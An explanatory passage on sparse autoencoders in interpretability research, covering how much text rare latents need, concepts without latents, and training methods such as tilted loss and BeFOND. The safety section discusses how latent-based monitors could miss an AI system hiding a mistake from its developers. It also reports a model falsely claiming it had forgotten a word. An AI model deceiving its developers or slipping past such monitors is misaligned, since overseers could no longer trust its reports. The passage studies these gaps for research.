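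Anthropic has tried both approaches. One test in the August 2024 issue of its *Circuits Updates* starts with pairs of sentences that differ in a single concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. It uses latents that fire on one sentence but not the other, so it favours latents that fire often. Another test takes random pairs of latents and asks a language model which of the two a given text is more likely to activate. Scores on both tests tended to improve as the SAEs' training loss improved, so the choice of sample may matter less for ranking SAEs than for estimating what share of their latents people can understand. For the sentence-pair test, Anthropic also computed scores that gave strong firings more weight, but this weighting doesn't correct for how often each latent fires.

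### How much text a rare latent needs

If firings are independent, a latent with firing frequency $p$ needs about $3/p$ tokens for a 95% chance of firing at least once, but one example is rarely enough to work out what the latent responds to. The table also gives the number of tokens needed for an average of 20 examples and for a 95% chance of at least 20.

| Firing frequency | 95% chance of one example | 20 examples on average | 95% chance of at least 20 |
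|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2 million | 2.8 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 20 million | 28 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 200 million | 280 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 20 billion | 28 billion |

Researchers often use much less text than this. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to explain each latent from 40 examples of text where it fired. The examples came from 10 million tokens of web text, split into passages of 256 tokens. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 latents, 30% of the latents fired no more than 200 times in this sample, and 15% never fired. In a smaller SAE with about 16,000 latents, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times.

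When Paulo and colleagues switched to a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, the share of latents that never fired fell from 15% to 1%, or from about 20,000 latents to about 1,300. Using passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, lowered the share from 15% to 5%. Many of the latents that seemed dead in the first sample therefore do fire on other text.

The choice of examples also affects the explanation. Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest examples often led to concise explanations that didn't cover the latent's weaker firings. Explanations based on random examples covered more of the weaker firings, sometimes at the expense of the strongest. Sampling evenly across activation strengths could make the explanation too broad to be useful. With a rare latent, the researcher may have to use every example and have none left to test the explanation.

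All these token counts are too low because firings come in bursts. Suppose a latent fires on one token in ten million overall, but 50 times in each document where it fires at all. A sample of 200 million tokens will contain an average of 20 firings but only 0.4 documents with any, so there is a 67% chance that the latent never fires in the sample. A 95% chance of finding at least one such document requires 1.5 billion tokens, and finding 20 requires 10 billion on average. Fifty firings in one document are also weak evidence of what the latent represents. If the document is a court ruling about a shipwreck, the latent could represent courts, ships, insurance or the judge's prose style.

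Searching text about a likely topic can greatly reduce the amount of text needed to find examples. Suppose a topic takes up one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, and a latent fires on one in 1,000 of those tokens. Its overall frequency is one in ten million, so finding 20 examples takes about 200 million tokens of ordinary text but only 20,000 tokens about the topic. However, the researcher has to guess the topic first, and can't learn from that text what else the latent responds to. If this latent also fired on one in ten million unrelated tokens, about half of its firings in ordinary text would have nothing to do with the topic, and the targeted sample would include none of them.

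Filtering a general sample avoids writing or choosing text by hand, but the sample still has to be large enough. To measure the sensitivity of latents for four concepts, the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) used a language model to rate the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each, about 20 million tokens, to those concepts. The method worked for three of them, but the snippets contained too little about the fourth, the Golden Gate Bridge.

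### Concepts without a latent

More text won't help if the SAE has no latent for the concept. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token in each SAE. They counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

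| Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Some of the 22 million dead latents in the largest SAE may only be rare.

To check whether a concept had its own latent, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any explanation. In the largest SAE, they found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them.

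They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. For the largest SAE, that frequency is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. When they multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided.

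Zipf's law may explain this pattern. If the concept at rank $r$ appears with frequency $C/r$, and an SAE assigns its $N$ alive latents to the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept with a latent has frequency $C/N$. A threshold slightly below $1/N$ then corresponds to a $C$ slightly below 1. The match is rough because the name counts include other meanings, such as "lead" the verb, and miss mentions that don't use the name.

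By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion alive latents. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of text, so it would rise with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would take about 83 times as much text and 7,000 times as much compute, even if the share of dead latents didn't rise. A billion might still not be enough if SAEs also use many latents for common continuous features, a possibility that Michaud and colleagues leave open.

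Chris Olah of Anthropic argues in the July *Circuits Updates* that most of a model's features could be this rare. The largest SAE had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also provide information about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the model would need at least a hundred times as many features to have one for each. Olah compares these features to dark matter, which astronomers can detect only through its effects. The argument assumes that the model has a separate feature for each place, but the model might store some of this knowledge as combinations of more general features.

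Templeton and colleagues similarly point out that an SAE with latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can identify New York City without a latent for it. The borough result therefore shows that the SAE's latents are an incomplete list of the model's concepts, but not that its reconstructions lose all information about the boroughs without latents.

### Rare concepts that matter for safety

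Many concepts related to safety aren't rare in ordinary text, because novels and news stories are full of lying, betrayal and crime. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, biding one's time, scam emails and making biological weapons. These latents show that the model represents these subjects, as one would expect from its training text, but not that it lies or intends to.

More specific concepts could easily fall below the threshold. For example, an AI system hiding a mistake from its developers might come up less than once in 12 million tokens of ordinary text, even though deception in general is common. An SAE might then have latents for concealment, mistakes and AI systems but none for the combination. A monitoring system that relied on a dedicated latent would not work, and one that used the concealment latent would also raise false alarms on unrelated text, such as spy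 novels.

The gap may be wider for behaviour that occurs only when a model talks to users, because the SAEs' training data contained no text formatted as conversations between a person and Claude. Many latents still fired on such conversations, and some text-trained latents responded to images, so they generalise to unfamiliar inputs. But an SAE can't learn a new latent for something that never occurs in its training data.

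General latents can still be useful when no specific one exists. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, which it can't do, and it falsely claimed that it had. They noticed that a latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they raised its activation to twice the usual maximum, the model revealed the word and said that it couldn't forget. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. They found the conflict latent by looking at which latents fired, without guessing the concept in advance. Sampling by activation works well for explaining a single response, but it can't show which relevant concepts lack a latent.

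How much a failed search should change someone's mind depends on the chance $q$ that it would have succeeded if the model had the concept. If the prior probability that the model has the concept is $\pi$, and the search never finds a latent for a concept that the model lacks, then after a failed search the probability is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\pi}{1-q\,\pi}$$

If the probability starts at 50%, a failed search lowers it to 29% when $q = 0.6$, the success rate for London boroughs. For a concept well below the frequency threshold, $q$ might be 0.05, and a failed search lowers the probability only to 49%.

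Even a fairly common concept can be missing from a particular SAE by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. Latents that appeared in more SAEs tended to be easier to interpret, but a significant fraction of those found in only one also had high interpretability scores. Searching several SAEs therefore gives better evidence that a concept is absent than searching one, at least for concepts common enough to be learned. A latent can also exist but not fire on the test phrase because of low sensitivity or absorption.

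*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches SAE latents to labels on photographs of birds. The latent matched to purple underparts retrieved four images, none of which showed a bird with purple underparts. The paper attributes this to the dataset having too few such birds for the SAE to learn from.

When someone already has a specific concept in mind, it makes more sense to write examples with and without it and train a classifier on the model's activations. In the 113-task evaluation that Peng and colleagues summarise, such classifiers did at least as well as SAE latents, even when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. The evidence is more mixed when there are only a handful of examples. Templeton and colleagues built directions from the same few examples they had used to find latents, and in most cases those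 directions failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where the latents succeeded.

### Training SAEs to find rarer concepts

Changing the training text can lower the frequency threshold. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a small sample of text about a subject, retrieved similar passages from a large collection, and continued training an existing SAE on them. For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by keywords, especially on physics text in a different format. The resulting SAE covered more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general text.

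Muhamed and colleagues also tried replacing the average loss with a *tilted* loss, which gives more weight to tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly:

$$\tilde L = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,t L_j}\right)$$

$L_j$ is the loss on token $j$ in a batch of $n$ tokens. The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when $t$ is near zero, and close to the highest loss in the batch when $t$ is very large. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1, and one token with a rare concept has a loss of 3. The rare token has 1% of the influence on training in an ordinary average, and 99.6% when $t = 5$. This helps if the loss is high because the concept is rare, but a token of garbled text with the same loss would get the same weight. The researchers found that tilting made SAEs better at detecting concepts, but the latents controlled those concepts somewhat less precisely. They suggest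 using specialised SAEs to detect deception, but their experiments covered physics, toxic language and professional biographies.

A newer approach changes how the SAE learns from each example. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, point out that with ordinary gradient descent, a latent's direction changes only when the latent is active. If $\phi_i$ is the current direction, $\phi_i^\star$ is the right one and $p_i$ is the firing frequency, then, ignoring overlap with other latents, the average update is proportional to

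$$p_i\,(\phi_i^\star - \phi_i)$$

A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 therefore learns 1,000 times more slowly than one that fires on one token in 100. The BeFOND method rescales each update according to how much it changes the probabilities that the SAE assigns to its data. In this simplified case, it divides each update by the latent's firing probability, $p_i$, so both latents learn at the same rate.

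On artificial data with known features, BeFOND detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. In a concept detection test on Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND with about 524,000 latents needed about 6 million training tokens to match existing SAEs trained on 8 billion. It also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other SAEs mostly stopped improving.

The Gemma result is strong evidence that SAEs can learn from far less text, but weaker evidence that they can find very rare concepts. The concept-detection tests that Vafaii and colleagues used from *SAEBench* cover common subjects such as professions, languages and product reviews. Rescaling also can't replace missing examples, and a concept found in one token in ten million has a 55% chance of never appearing in 6 million tokens. To test BeFOND on rare concepts, researchers could train it and an ordinary SAE with the same number of alive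 latents on billions of tokens, then repeat the search for London boroughs in both.
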